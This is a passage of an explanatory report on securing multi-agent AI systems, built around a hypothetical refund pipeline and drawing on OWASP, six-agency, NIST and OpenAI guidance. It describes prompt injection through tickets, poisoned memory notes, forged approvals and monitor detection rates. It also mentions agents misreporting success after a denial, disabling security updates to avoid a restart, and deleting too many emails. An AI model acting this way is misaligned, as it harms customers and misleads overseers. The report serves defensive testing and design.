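| Staff stop a worker with a valid token | Someone uses the token after the stop | The test ledger shows a later payment |

Testers should check the ledger, server and mailbox for the effects of the agent's actions. The agent's final report isn't reliable evidence, because it may show success after a denial or omit a harmful payment.

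Suppose two pipelines each face 300 attacks and process 300 honest refunds, with these invented results:

| | Attacks with an attempt | Attacks with a completed effect | Honest refunds completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline A | 60 | 0 | 285 |
| Pipeline B | 3 | 3 | 294 |

Pipeline B's model resists attacks better than Pipeline A's, but nothing stopped the harmful calls it did make, so B's losses will rise if an attacker finds wording that works more often. In Pipeline A, other controls stopped every harmful call the model made. Those controls may also have blocked some legitimate refunds, so the company should check why A completed fewer.

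Zero effects in 300 attacks is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1% at 95% confidence, if the trials were independent and similar to future attacks. The evidence about the controls themselves is weaker because only 60 harmful calls reached them, so they could still fail up to about 5% of the time.

The company can test the controls more thoroughly by replacing the model with a script that makes the harmful call in every trial, as Mellafe Zuvic did with LangChain. It should still run the full test with the real model, because the script covers only the calls its author thought of.

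*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* shows why testers need to count both the impending violations a monitor detects and the unsafe effects that still occur. Its monitor detected 89.2% of 120 points at which an agent was about to break a rule. When software used those warnings to block actions, the rate of unsafe effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent.

OpenAI also recommends practicing the response to a compromised tool and to an attempted transfer of sensitive data. In a refund drill, staff should measure how long they take to stop the worker and how long its token remains usable, and check whether they can find every affected payment. They should repeat the tests after changing the model, its instructions or its tools.

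### OWASP's list for agents

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario) introduced OWASP's separate list for agents in December 2025. Seven of the list's ten entries closely match problems in the refund pipeline.

| Entry | Example in the refund pipeline |
|---|---|
| ASI01: Agent Goal Hijack | A ticket makes the intake agent try to change the refund account |
| ASI02: Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The payments worker uses `issue_refund` to pay a thief |
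| ASI03: Identity and Privilege Abuse | A thief exploits a key that can pay any account |
| ASI06: Memory and Context Poisoning | A false note redirects a later customer's refund |
| ASI07: Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Someone adds a forged approval to the case file |
| ASI08: Cascading Failures | The agents rely on a wrong order number |
| ASI09: Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A convincing summary leads a person to approve a theft |

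The other entries cover the supply chain (ASI04), unexpected code execution (ASI05) and rogue agents (ASI10). They would matter more if the company added outside tools or let the agents run code.

The categories overlap. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes tool misuse as a possible result of excessive privileges or poisoned input, so the altered refund could fit ASI01, ASI02 and ASI03 at once. The list works well for finding missing tests, but companies may classify the same incident differently. Sotiropoulos and his coauthors present all ten entries as risks that early users have experienced, but their announcement names an incident for only six.

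### The six-agency guidance and its limit on use

The guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies published in May 2026 divides the risks into five classes:

- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker misuses its identity.
- **Design and configuration:** the company connects components insecurely or checks permissions only at the start.
- **Behavior:** an agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, such as disabling security updates to avoid a restart.
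- **Structure:** connections between agents and tools let a failure spread.
- **Accountability:** staff can't determine which decision or component caused the harm.

The agencies advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this advice seems to rule out the refund pipeline, which reads customer records and sends money. A company might argue that an $80 limit and a fixed destination make each payment low-risk. The agencies don't set a threshold for "low-risk" that would settle the question.

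Under a cautious reading of the guidance, the agents could sort tickets and prepare cases while ordinary software makes the payments. But the research agent would still read private data. The agencies also suggest considering simpler ways to handle repetitive work, and a form with fixed rules might process many refunds without an agent.

The agencies also recommend that several agents approve actions of moderate importance, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. This advice needs care, because agents that share a model and a summary aren't independent reviewers.

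### NIST AI 800-5 and the definition of an incident

*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (NIST AI 800-5; Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) summarizes public comments and doesn't set requirements. Commenters widely agreed that agents create new security threats and that concern about security is slowing their adoption. They also agreed that established security practices remain relevant but need to be adapted.

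NIST asked about hostile input, insecure models and harmful actions that occur without an attacker. In their replies, companies and other groups often requested similar controls. Wallsten's *Securing AI Agent Systems* lists an enforcement layer with fixed rules, separate identities with limited credentials, monitoring with a way to undo actions, and more human oversight for higher risks. This agreement is useful evidence of what people in the field want, but it doesn't prove that the controls work, and many commenters sell agents or security products.

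US government guidance follows the usual definition of a security incident and focuses on events that occur "without lawful authority". Anthropic pointed out that this is a problem in practice because an agent can cause harm while using access it was legitimately given. In Anthropic's example, a user asks an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a particular person. The user wants to delete only that person's emails from the last month, but the agent deletes everything in either group.

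A company that waits for evidence of stolen credentials might not treat a refund to the wrong customer as an incident. OpenAI uses a broader definition that includes any failure or misuse that creates, or could plausibly create, an unauthorized effect, so the refund would start an investigation even if every token was valid.

### How OpenAI's guide compares

OpenAI's August 2026 guide for companies deploying agents recommends giving each agent a distinct identity, limiting its authority to the task, treating what it reads as untrusted, enforcing limits outside the model and planning for operation. Under the guide, a provider that hosts a company's agents has to secure its platform, but the company remains responsible for the access it grants.

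The OWASP list, the agencies and OpenAI describe broadly the same dangers from hostile text and excessive authority. The agencies and OpenAI also agree on approval for high-impact actions, detailed logs and regular testing. They differ mainly in that the agencies restrict agents to low-risk work, while OpenAI allows a company to expand an agent's access as evidence accumulates that the limits work. OpenAI has a commercial interest in wider use, but its approach at least gives companies a way to justify each expansion.

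Some advice in both documents is too general to test as written. A company can turn it into specific tests:

| General advice | Specific test for the refund pipeline |
|---|---|
| Consider how trustworthy a data source is (agencies) | A ticket can't supply the destination for an automatic refund |
| Validate all inputs robustly (agencies) | The payments API rejects a negative amount and an unknown account |
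| Give agents only the access they need (OpenAI) | The research agent can't open an order from another customer's case |
| Balance security with productivity (OpenAI) | At least 98% of honest refunds finish within one business day |

The 98% target is only an example, and each company would have to choose its own. Other recommendations are specific enough to test. For instance, the agencies say agents should have no write access to logs, and a tester can check this by trying to change a log from the agent's account.

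### How well do security frameworks cover agents?

In March 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tried to compare the available guidance more systematically. They scored 16 security frameworks on a three-point scale for each of 193 threats to groups of agents. The threats fell into nine categories.

The frameworks did worst on non-determinism, an agent's tendency to act differently when given the same task, with an average score of 1.231. Data leakage was next worst at 1.340. Nguyen and colleagues considered an average of 2 the minimum a framework should reach. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative had the best overall coverage, at 65.3%, while a toolkit from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) led on development and operation.

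The precise scores deserve little trust. AI generated the original list of about 1,700 possible threats, and a single certified professional did the initial review. The paper was published before the planned literature search for each threat was finished. Some threats are familiar, such as people approving too many requests. Others are quite speculative, such as an attacker faking an agent's efficiency figures so that other agents will trust it.

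Nguyen and colleagues report 65.3% overall coverage for OWASP's initiative, but also that no framework covers a majority of any category. These results can't both be true if coverage means the same thing in each. The 65.3% may be a share of the maximum score rather than a share of the threats covered.

Even accurate scores would measure only whether a framework addresses a threat, not whether its advice works. A framework could score well by mentioning every problem in the refund pipeline, and a company following it might still let the payments worker send $80 to `acct_ATTACKER`. The comparison is more useful as a list of possible gaps that the company can check against its own tests.
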